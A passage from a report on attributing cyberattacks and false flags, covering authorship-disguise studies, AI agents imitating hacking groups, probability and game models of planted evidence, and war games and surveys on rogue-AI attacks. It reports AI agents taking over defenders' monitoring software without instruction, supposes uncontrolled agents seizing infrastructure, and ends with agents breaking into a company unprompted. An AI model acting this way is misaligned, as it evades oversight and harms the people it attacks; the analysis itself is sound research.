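The rows are not directly comparable, since the classifiers chose from a list of suspects and the language models compared pairs of programs. But in all three studies, impersonation was harder than avoiding recognition because it requires a particular wrong answer. With 204 suspects, a programmer avoids recognition if the classifier picks any of the 203 wrong names, but an impersonation succeeds only if it picks the name of the person being imitated.

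The imitations may have had almost no effect on the language models. When the same two models compared undisguised programs by different people, they wrongly matched 2 to 24 percent of them, nearly the same range as for the imitations. Choi and colleagues conclude that language models resist deception better than older classifiers do. The imitation results support this, but the models still missed a large share of the programmers who hid their own style without imitating anyone else. The disguises were also designed to fool older classifiers, so a forger who practised against a language model might do better.

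In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven language models to recognise authors, using 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. Disguising the code fooled an older method 42 percent of the time and six of the seven models less often. Many of the remaining mistakes were unrelated to disguise. Programmers often solve the same narrow problem in the same way, and very short pieces of code contain too little style to identify anyone.

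None of these experiments compares code people write alone with code they write with an AI assistant, so they don't show whether AI erases personal style. If an assistant's habits did replace the programmer's, the programmer would be harder to recognize, but the code wouldn't look like any particular rival's work.

### AI agents posing as threat groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to imitate five threat groups, including Lazarus and Sandworm, in attacks on test networks. Every agent ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions drawn from its assigned group's page in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and the groups that use them. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, but almost none of the ten on the better-protected military network made any progress.

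On the company network, the share of an agent's methods that also appeared in its group's profile ranged from 55 percent for the agent posing as Lazarus to 80 percent for the one posing as APT29. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model can now run a false flag, and that this undermines attribution based on working methods.

The researchers compared each agent's methods with the profile it had been told to follow, but they did not ask any analyst to look at an attack and name the group. The experiment therefore does not show whether analysts would blame the group being imitated. Nor is a match with a profile strong evidence of identity, because most groups use methods that others also use. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, found that only 34 percent of the groups in ATT&CK have a technique that no other listed group uses. They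 then combined ATT&CK with a larger catalogue and added the software each group uses and the security flaws it exploits. Even then, 64 percent of groups had nothing unique. An agent told to act like Lazarus might therefore match Sandworm's profile almost as well.

The agents also left out much of what real investigators look for. They did not get in through deceptive emails, write their own malware or cover their tracks. In the Olympic case, the emails led Michael Matonis to Sandworm.

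Balassone and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as "too generic". All 20 attacks began with the same few techniques, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software, although none of the five profiles included that instruction. An analyst who saw several of these attacks might well suspect that a single attacker was behind all five groups.

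The experiment tested one model in one company's software, so other agents may behave differently. A preliminary test with different software gave similar matches for two of the groups. For now, the experiment is better evidence that AI agents can hide who is using them than that they can frame someone else.

### Can attribution systems detect a false flag?

Researchers have built many systems to attribute attacks automatically, but few published studies seem to test them against deliberate framing. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a false-flag task in which a language model must judge whether a clue, such as text that mimics another group's tools, is intentionally misleading. The yes-or-no question reveals that deception is possible. Simko's volunteers did much better against forgeries once they knew that, so the task is easier than noticing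 a false flag unprompted.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tested language models on general reasoning about threat-intelligence reports, not on naming a culprit. The models answered 43 to 53 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing.

*AURA* (2025) uses several AI agents to attribute attacks to groups and countries. To allow for deception, its designers also scored it on whether the real culprit was among its two best guesses. This makes the scoring more lenient but doesn't test the system against forged evidence. A government deciding whether to retaliate needs to identify a single culprit, and a good false flag could push the real one out of the top two.

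*ARCANE* (2026) tries to recognise returning attackers by the signals their malware sends over the network. Its method was right 21 to 25 percent of the time, however hard the attackers tried to avoid recognition. The paper presents this as robustness, but attackers have little reason to hide from a method that is usually wrong even when they don't. The test did not cover attackers who imitate a particular rival.

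Karafili, Wang and Lupu (2019), in *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks*, designed a system to handle conflicting evidence. One of its rules treats whoever claims an attack as the likely culprit. A second rule overrides the first if the claimant lacked the ability to carry out the attack. The second rule could expose a false front such as CyberCaliphate if someone had correctly judged the group's abilities. The researchers took their rules from published investigations and did not check whether they were correct.

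Any system that learns from past cases can repeat the mistakes in them. Rani and colleagues expect automation to reduce human error and bias in attribution. But a system trained in 2018 on Britain's public warnings would probably have learned that the Neuron implant was Turla's work and attributed attacks by the Iranians to Turla.

### From short programs to real malware

Most of the authorship experiments use short programs by a single author, often fewer than a hundred lines long. Malware is usually longer, may have several authors, and normally reaches investigators as compiled machine instructions. Compiling removes some of the author's style but not all of it. Schneier on Security's *De-Anonymizing Users from their Coding Styles* (2016) quotes a study that matched compiled programs to their programmers with 96 percent accuracy among 20 programmers and 52 percent among 600. The researchers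 turned off the compiler's optimisations, which would have removed more of the style.

The drop from 96 to 52 percent shows how much the results depend on the number of suspects. Most of these experiments also guarantee that the real author is on the list. Choi and colleagues used Java programs to test what happens when the real author is missing. The models could answer that none of the candidates had written the program, and nobody had planted any evidence. GPT-4o still named an innocent candidate in 82 to 91 percent of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 33 to 57 percent. An investigator who compares new malware only with known groups risks the same mistake if the attacker is an uncatalogued group.

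Real investigators can also use evidence from servers, the choice of victims and secret intelligence, which the authorship experiments did not include. A forger who fools a classifier has faked only one kind of evidence, so these success rates probably overstate how often a state could frame another by imitating its code. But states also have options that the volunteers lacked, as when Turla stole the Iranians' code and so did not have to imitate an Iranian programmer's style.

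## Mathematical models of blame when evidence can be forged

An investigator who finds a rare trace of one group's work has to judge how likely it is that somebody else put it there. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to do the sum. It takes the odds before the evidence came in and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

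odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### How the risk of planting weakens a rare match

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An investigator thinks a suspect state and an unknown rival are equally likely to have carried out an attack, so the odds are 1 to 1. The malware contains a build record identical to one in the suspect's earlier programs. The probability of such a match is 0.9 if the suspect did it and 0.001, by coincidence, if the rival did. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900, so the investigator can be 99.9 percent confident that the suspect is guilty.

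Now suppose that rivals plant such a match, as the Olympic hackers did with Lazarus's Rich header, in 5 percent of their attacks. If a rival carried out the attack, the probability of a match is 0.05 plus the small chance of a coincidence in the other 95 percent of attacks, or about 0.051. The likelihood ratio drops to about 18 and confidence to about 95 percent, so the risk of blaming the wrong state rises from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 19.

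| How often rivals plant the match | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the suspect did it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 900 | 99.9% |
| 1% of attacks | 82 | 98.8% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |

Once planting is possible, the rarity of the match hardly matters. If the probability of a coincidence were one in a million, the likelihood ratio without planting would be 900,000. With planting at 5 percent, it would still be only 18, because nearly all the false matches come from forgers. Kaspersky found that no other file in its collection had the Bluenoroff header, which made a coincidence very unlikely but did not change the chance of a forgery.

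Nobody knows the real planting rate, because undetected forgeries are missing from the record. The rate must differ between kinds of evidence, and it may be rising if Balassone and colleagues are right that AI agents now let individuals pass for state hacking groups.

The starting odds also matter. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) gives the example of a crime on an island where Fred lives with 1,000 other people. Fred's DNA matches a partial profile from the scene that one person in 100 shares. The likelihood ratio is 100, but about ten other islanders would also match, so the chance that the DNA is Fred's is only 1 in 11. In the cyberattack example, if the odds against the suspect's guilt had started at 10 to 1, the match would have raised confidence to 99 percent without planting but only to 64 percent with it.

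Fenton and Neil also warn that a likelihood ratio can mislead if it compares two explanations and omits a third. Suppose a clue has a probability of 0.2 if North Korea carried out an attack, 0.1 if China did and 0.9 if Russia did. An analyst who compares only North Korea with China would find that the clue favours North Korea by two to one. But if all three were equally likely at the start, the clue cuts the probability of North Korean guilt from 33 to 17 percent.

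### Several clues from one forger

Investigators rarely rely on one clue. Fenton and Neil explain that multiplying the likelihood ratios of several clues works only if the clues are independent once we know who did it. In their example, an eyewitness identification would have a likelihood ratio of 5 on its own, but only 3 if the witness already knows that the suspect's DNA matched, because the witness would then be more inclined to pick the suspect anyway.

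Planted clues can depend on each other much more strongly. Suppose the investigator in the first example finds a second clue, just as rare as the build record and just as easy to plant. A rival who plants one clue will probably plant the other, so the investigator can't multiply 18 by 18 to get a ratio of more than 300. If rivals always plant both or neither, the probability of finding both is 0.05 if the rival did it and 0.81 if the suspect did. The ratio is then about 16, so the second clue adds nothing to the 18 from the first. One team could have copied all three North Korean clues in Olympic Destroyer (the file name, wiping routine and header) in the same week.

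A clue that the forger could not have planted is much stronger evidence. An investigator might also find a link to the suspect's private servers that is 20 times more likely if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. The combined ratio would then be about 350, provided that planting the header did not make the link more likely.

### What a discovered forgery proves

If the investigator can show that the build record is a forgery, the same match becomes evidence for the suspect's innocence. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then depends on how likely each party was to forge the record. Rivals forge it in 5 percent of their attacks. The suspect might also forge its own record, hoping that investigators would find the forgery and clear it, but this example assumes it would do so in only 1 in 1,000 attacks. The forgery is therefore 50 times as probable if a rival carried out the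 attack, and confidence in the suspect's guilt falls from 95 percent to about 2 percent.

This result depends on how often states try such a double bluff. If the suspect tried it in 1 percent of its attacks, the probability of its guilt would still be about 17 percent. The forgery also weakens the other clues against the suspect, since whoever planted one clue may have planted the rest.

The other 98 percent is shared among all the rival states that might have attacked. If five rivals were equally likely to have attacked and equally likely to forge that record, each would have a probability of just under 20 percent. The discovery multiplies each rival's probability by the same factor, so it cannot distinguish between them. Kaspersky faced this problem in March 2018, when it had proved that the header was forged but could not say by whom. To narrow down the suspects, investigators need evidence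 that is more probable if one rival attacked than if another did, such as the servers that Matonis traced.

Most checks for forgery are less conclusive than Kaspersky's. The usual game-theoretic models of deception assume nobody can detect a lie, but *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017) adds a detector that gives the recipient of a message some evidence about whether it is true. Suppose, again for illustration, that a detector catches 60 percent of forged build records but raises a false alarm on 2 percent of genuine ones. If it raises no alarm, confidence in the suspect's guilt rises from 95 to 98 percent. If it raises an alarm, confidence falls to 37 percent, which is not enough to support an accusation or to clear the suspect.

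### Why suspicion of one state encourages others

So far the planting rate has been a fixed number, but real attackers decide whether to attack, and whom to imitate, partly by guessing whom the victim will blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies these decisions using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Its model has several potential attackers and one defender.

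1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to use it.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about the attack. The signal may be that nothing unusual has happened.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

An attacker gains from attacking but loses if the defender retaliates against it. The defender would always rather not be attacked. Retaliating against the guilty party recovers some of the defender's loss, and retaliating against an innocent one carries an extra cost. If that cost is 1 and the benefit of retaliation is 0.25, the defender should retaliate only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked.

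The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues give examples of each. In 1998 the United States at first blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test.

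The main result is that attackers affect each other even if they have no contact. Suppose that the evidence fits Arland and Corvia equally well. If both attack equally often, Belmark should think each has a 50 percent chance of being guilty. If Arland starts attacking three times as often as Corvia, Corvia's share of the suspicion falls to 25 percent. Corvia then faces less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more often. The escalation is limited because suspicion depends on their relative attack rates. If both doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before.

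A state's bad reputation can therefore protect others. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* applies the idea to Titan Rain, a series of break-ins in the early 2000s in which hackers stole US Army helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software. The traces led to China, but the United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues suggest that it held back partly because anyone who wanted to hide had good reason to work through Chinese computers. This doubt about who was responsible also helps China if it is guilty.

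The model also gives a reason not to focus on the worst offenders. If the defender assumed that every attack came from the most aggressive state, all the others could attack freely. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that if the US focused on China and Russia and retaliated after every attack, it would tempt other adversaries to attack and risk punishing the wrong adversary.

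### When better detection makes things worse

In the model, better detection deters attacks if it reduces false alarms or if the defender can identify who is behind the newly detected attacks. It can weaken deterrence if those attacks are hard to attribute.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical conflict in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but when it detects something, the evidence is good enough to act on. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent.

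Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Looking Saudi is no longer reliable evidence that an attack came from Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia now attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that Israel is behind apparently Israeli attacks also drops below 75 percent, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. Israel then attacks whenever it can, too.

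Even a perfectly reliable clue can lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States learns of a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When an attack comes from North Korean servers without that code, American analysts become less sure that North Korea was responsible, or that there was an attack at all. In Baliga and colleagues' example, the United States retaliates half as often in such cases, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25 to 33 percent.

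The effect requires attackers to know roughly what the defender can detect, which is plausible when security firms publish their methods. It also arises because the defender chooses its response after each attack. A defender that could commit in advance would deter more attacks by promising harsher retaliation when the evidence is clear. It might also promise to retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous.

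### Which states attackers choose to imitate

Baliga and colleagues extend the model to false flags by letting one attacker imitate the others. They find that, other things being equal, the attacker will more often imitate a state that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. Ease of identification matters because, if a state's own attacks are usually easy to recognise, evidence that points to it is especially convincing, which a forger can exploit.

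North Korea fits this description well. It had attacked South Korea before, and published reports made its malware easy to copy. But because several of the model's reasons apply at once, the Olympic case doesn't show which of them mattered to the GRU. Baliga and colleagues also cite Turla's use of Iranian tools as an attempt to exploit Iran's reputation. That case is weaker support, since Turla seems to have wanted the Iranians' access more than their reputation.

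The extension leaves out much of what happened in these cases. Only one attacker can imitate others, because if several could, the model would no longer give a single prediction. A failed imitation produces evidence against some other state, so the defender never receives proof of a forgery like the one Kaspersky found. Only one attacker acts at a time, whereas APT34 and Turla were on the same network at the same time. The model also assumes that attackers always want to avoid blame. This excludes the case Maurer described in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), in which a state uses a thin disguise and expects one capable rival to see through it.

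The model also doesn't let the accused speak before the defender retaliates, so it has no place for a denial or a claim that a rogue AI was responsible. Baliga and colleagues suggest adding such messages, but note that each attacker would send only those that minimised its own chance of facing retaliation. If a guilty state would make a claim as readily as an innocent one, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief about who is guilty.

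### When a victim should stay silent

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that victims often know who attacked them and say nothing. When Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear facility under construction, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel.

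The "blame game" has two players. A decides whether to attack, and B then decides whether to blame A publicly. A is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, perhaps because B can strike back or because A is in a weak diplomatic position. B is knowledgeable if it knows whether A is vulnerable. Otherwise, B has to rely on its own estimate of how likely A is to be vulnerable. A does not know whether B is knowledgeable.

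Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings B a gain, *g*. Blaming an invulnerable one makes B look weak or invites retaliation, at a cost *C*. Silence also has a cost, *n*, such as public anger at the government's inaction. A victim that is not knowledgeable should blame A if it thinks the probability that A is vulnerable is higher than

(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

If the gain is 2, the cost of a failed accusation is 6 and the cost of silence is 1 (illustrative values), B should speak only if it is more than 62.5 percent confident. If public anger raises the cost of silence to 3, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent, although B has learned nothing more about the attack. Edwards and colleagues see this kind of pressure behind the US decision to blame Russia for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, despite President Obama's doubts that shaming Russia would work.

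An invulnerable A always attacks, however good B's evidence is. A vulnerable A that expects B to blame it attacks only if the gain is larger than the harm from being blamed. If a vulnerable A thinks B lacks the confidence to accuse it, A must weigh the chance that B knows more than it seems to. With a gain of 1 from attacking and a loss of 4 from blame, A should hold back if it thinks that chance is above 25 percent. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim seldom benefits from being the only side to improve its attribution, although peace may be more stable if both sides improve.

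The paper explicitly excludes "false flag incidents", but it uses the term for cases in which the victim, B, blames A while knowing that A is innocent, rather than cases in which B is deceived. The model does allow B to blame A by mistake, either because a third party attacked B or because an accident looked like an attack. A may then treat the accusation as an attack on itself. A successful false flag could start a conflict in the same way.

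Edwards and colleagues also describe a case similar to a rogue-AI claim. In 2008 the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, which Hamas governed. Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for any attack from Gaza. In the model, such a threat gives Hamas a reason to restrain Islamic Jihad, whether or not Hamas ordered the rockets, if Hamas is vulnerable and has more to lose from blame than to gain from the attacks.

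For attribution, the model's main weakness is that it treats two kinds of ignorance as one. B counts as not knowledgeable if it cannot tell whether A is vulnerable or if it cannot convincingly show that A carried out the attack. A forged clue affects only the second. The gains and losses are also very hard to measure, as Edwards and colleagues admit. Anyone explaining a past case can choose values that fit, by assuming that silence would have been very harmful if the victim spoke up, or that an accusation would have been if it kept quiet. The historical examples therefore illustrate the model but don't test it.

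### Planted clues as counter-arguments

Both games reduce the evidence to a signal or a degree of confidence. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) instead aims to represent how analysts argue about it. Its system, InCA, keeps two sets of statements. One contains observations with probabilities, such as that a program was compiled on an English-language computer. The other contains conclusions, which may contradict each other, such as that a certain country had the motive or ability to attack.

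InCA builds arguments for and against each suspect, then searches for arguments that defeat them. An argument is accepted if every argument against it is defeated. A more specific argument normally defeats a more general one. For example, "Tweety is a penguin, so it can't fly" defeats "Tweety is a bird, so it can fly". Because the observations are uncertain, InCA gives a range of probabilities. In one invented case, it puts the probability that a country was capable of an attack between 50 and 100 percent.

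Shakarian and colleagues suggest handling planted clues by adding rules that generate counter-arguments. For Olympic Destroyer, the first argument might be that the wiper has a Bluenoroff header, so Lazarus made it. The counter-argument would be that the header describes a different program, so someone copied it and the match is not evidence that Lazarus made the wiper. An analyst could then see which step of the reasoning had failed, which they could not do with a single probability.

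The 2014 paper only sketches this use and does not test it on a real deception. The later hacking-contest study by Nunes and colleagues did not clearly test it on one either. A rule about forged headers also needs a fact to trigger it. An analyst could have written the rule before the Olympics, but it would not have helped clear Lazarus until Soumenkov compared the header with the program it was in.

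## War games and surveys on acting without knowing the attacker

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender retaliates once it is confident enough about who attacked. Real governments also have to act before then. Researchers have studied what people do at that stage through war games, in which small groups talk through an invented crisis, and surveys that describe an attack to hundreds or thousands of people.

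### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the exercises that come closest to the rogue-AI problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run had between 11 and 14 players. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

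The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first of two turns, they learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries had reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had started taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

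In the first turn, every group discussed who was most likely responsible. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, but they describe how much the answer mattered.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
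| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. If China had launched the attack and persuaded Washington that a rogue AI was responsible, the Americans would have been coordinating their defences with the attacker. Blaming China for a rogue AI's attack would have meant mobilising against the country whose help they most needed.

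Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

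All four groups wanted a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, ideally one set up before the crisis. They asked for it in the second turn, after they had learned that AI agents were responsible. They were willing to work with a rival against a threat to both countries, but they might not have believed China if it had blamed a rogue AI in the first turn, when it was still a suspect. The players also wanted ways to find out who owned an attacking AI agent and whether the attack was an accident, which are questions a rogue-AI claim would raise.

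Participants in an exercise about advanced AI have reason to suspect an AI from the start, which officials in a real crisis might not. The designers also decided in advance that AI agents would be responsible, because they wanted to explore a loss of control, so the scenario's outcome is not evidence of how often a rogue AI would be the real culprit.

### Other exercises

The four runs are a small part of RAND's work. The web page of the group responsible, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, mentions hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI. But two reports from 2026 deal with different problems. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from the same series, covers ten exercises with 119 participants on biological threats created with AI.

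*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the officials did not have to work out whether a state or an AI was behind the attacks. However, they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of the model's risks. A government would have a similar problem if a state accused of an attack claimed that its AI agent had gone rogue, since that state would hold much of the evidence about the agent.

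In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Washington in which participants, some of them playing China, received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's report on the exercise, describes the questions participants struggled with but not whom they blamed.

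In several war games about more conventional cyberattacks, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind an attack, according to a think tank report reposted on the website The Republic of Agora (2025). Attribution was most uncertain in the game involving Russia. Players still felt pressure to act, and one said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

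### How doubt affects support for retaliation

Surveys can isolate the effect of doubt because researchers can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit and how long it took to identify one. Support for retaliation was high regardless of the damage. Uncertain or late attribution reduced it for both physical attacks and cyberattacks, and had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. However, respondents had to judge from a short government statement, and the accused state did not reply.

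*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports a survey of 2,025 Americans, who compared pairs of scenarios and chose whether to retaliate and against which country. In a typical example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies are 70 percent certain that China attacked the United States, or 40 percent certain that Britain did. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. Answers also varied with the respondent's political party.

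A rival is more likely to attack, but the agencies' stated certainty should already take that into account, so anyone who is more suspicious of a rival for that reason counts it twice. Respondents may also have wanted to spare an ally for reasons unrelated to its guilt. Whatever the reason, Americans would probably be less receptive to a rogue-AI claim from Beijing than to the same claim from London.

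The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a survey that found Americans highly sceptical of retaliating for a real attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign. But survey experiments have repeatedly found them quick to support retaliation for physical attacks, even hypothetical ones. Their restraint over SolarWinds may reflect a belief that spying deserves a milder response than sabotage, rather than doubt about the culprit.

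### When a state can disown the attacker

A state can deny an attack even when everyone knows it was involved, for example by claiming that a group it sponsors acted without orders. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested how future army officers respond to this. They had 735 cadets at the US Military Academy (West Point) read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The six versions varied the attacker (Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor) and whether the attack was armed or digital.

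The version with Iranian-sponsored insurgents is the closest parallel to a rogue-AI claim in these surveys. The cadets knew that Iran supported the attackers but could not know whether it had ordered the attack. The parallel is imperfect because insurgents can have their own aims and a state may have little control over them. A state that runs an AI agent has at least chosen its task and tools.

After digital attacks, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose a response that the researchers classed as escalation, compared with 5.0 percent after armed attacks. Part of this gap comes from the classification. A response counted as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with armed force, or an insurgent attack with an attack on the insurgents' state sponsor. A cadet responding to an armed attack by Iran's army had no option that counted as escalation, so even random answers would have produced more escalation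 after the deniable attacks.

Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' choices with random ones. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents launched a cyberattack, 54 percent of the cadets escalated, while chance would predict 43 percent. When the same insurgents used weapons, only 9 percent escalated, while chance would predict 29 percent. The gap between the two versions was 45 points, and random answers would have produced a gap of 14, so the classification explains only part of the difference.

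Fewer cadets chose the most severe response when Iran could disown the attackers. When Iran's army carried out the attack, 27 percent of the cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When insurgents with known ties to Iran did it, 7 percent did, even though 71 percent of the cadets given that scenario considered the ties strong. One cadet worried that the United States would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran without being able to prove Iranian backing.

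Unlike the RAND report, the experiment also breaks down whom the cadets suspected. Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 104 thought no state was supporting them. Another 44 suspected Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia. Yet 72 percent preferred to retaliate against the insurgents, and only 8 percent against the state they suspected.

The cadets could spare the sponsor because they had someone else to strike. If the attacker is a rogue AI, there may be no such target. RAND's players also wanted to strike back at the AI agents but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

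The cadet study and the 2023 experiment by the same researchers varied different things. The 2023 experiment varied how sure the government was about who had attacked, and doubt about the culprit reduced support for retaliation. In the later study, the cadets were always told who had attacked, but how easily a state could distance itself from the attack varied. They were no less willing to use military means, including cyber operations, when an attack was deniable. They were about ten percentage points more willing when the attackers were insurgents with no named sponsor than when they were Iran's army. These results seem to conflict, but people may hesitate to retaliate against someone who could be innocent and still be willing to hit a known attacker whose sponsor is in doubt.

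### Do people believe attributions and denials?

A government that has identified an attacker still has to convince its own public. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports two survey experiments on whether Americans have more confidence in an attribution if politicians, intelligence agencies or independent organisations endorse it. The researchers found political polarisation, especially over how much of a threat Russia poses in cyberspace, so the same evidence may convince only one party's voters.

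Other experiments have tested the effect of denials by the accused. In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked Americans to read a fictional news report in which warships sank two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and independent observers said the warships looked Iranian. Half the respondents then read that Iran had admitted the attack, and the other half that it had denied it. The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that doubt about Iran's guilt accounted for about a third of the drop. When the report named Qatar, a friendlier country, the denial's effect was about 50 percent larger.

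When a third version of the story added satellite images, eyewitnesses, foreign intelligence and independent journalism that all pointed to Iran, the denial had less than a quarter of its original effect on support for escalation. That smaller effect was not statistically significant by the researchers' own test, although the denial still made respondents less certain that Iran was responsible. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

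These experiments involved physical attacks, and cyber evidence is probably harder for the public to judge. They also compared only a complete denial with a complete admission. A rogue-AI claim falls between the two, because the accused state accepts that the attack came from its computers but denies ordering it. That admission might make the rest of its account more believable, or it might remove the doubt about who was responsible that makes denials effective.

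### The limits of games and surveys

War games are better at showing which questions matter to people than at predicting what governments will do. RAND's four groups were small, and the researchers did not randomly assign them different information, so nobody can tell how much the scenario shaped the discussion. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that AI companies' rehearsals for "the day after" a major AI-related attack repeat a thirty-year-old script from cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public panics. RAND also uses a "Day After" format, and players in two of its four exercises discussed how the public would react, including how to prevent panic. That concern may have come from the script as much as from the players' own experience.

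CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes more rigorous crisis games, run in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and different groups received different information about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Researchers could use the same method to test how players respond to a rival's claim that a rogue AI was responsible, by having the rival make the claim in half of the games and stay silent in the rest.

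Surveys have larger samples, but their respondents risk nothing by choosing to retaliate. Respondents also rarely pick some options that governments use. Only 12 percent of the West Point cadets answered an armed attack with a cyber operation, yet the United States did so in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and most will start their careers as junior officers, with little say in whether to attack another state.

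Chinese and Russian participants are almost entirely missing from this research, and game designers have started using AI to fill the gap. In the July 2026 exercise behind CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about the Arctic in which an AI played Russia. An AI player can reproduce a country's known habits, but no country has an established way of responding to claims that a rogue AI was responsible for an attack.

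In 2022, the Carnegie Endowment published essays by Chinese and American experts on public attribution. The essays can explain how Chinese experts view American accusations, but they cannot measure how Chinese officials would react under pressure, or whether those officials would believe the US government if it blamed a rogue AI for an attack on China.

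## How AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026 were traced to their source

When Talos wrote about Olympic Destroyer in February 2018, its researchers could not name a culprit, but they were sure there was one because "the malware did not write itself". In the older cases, a person had always picked the target and decided to attack, so investigators could assume that a person was responsible. But in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into an American company although nobody had told them to. The firm running them found out a week after the break-in ended.

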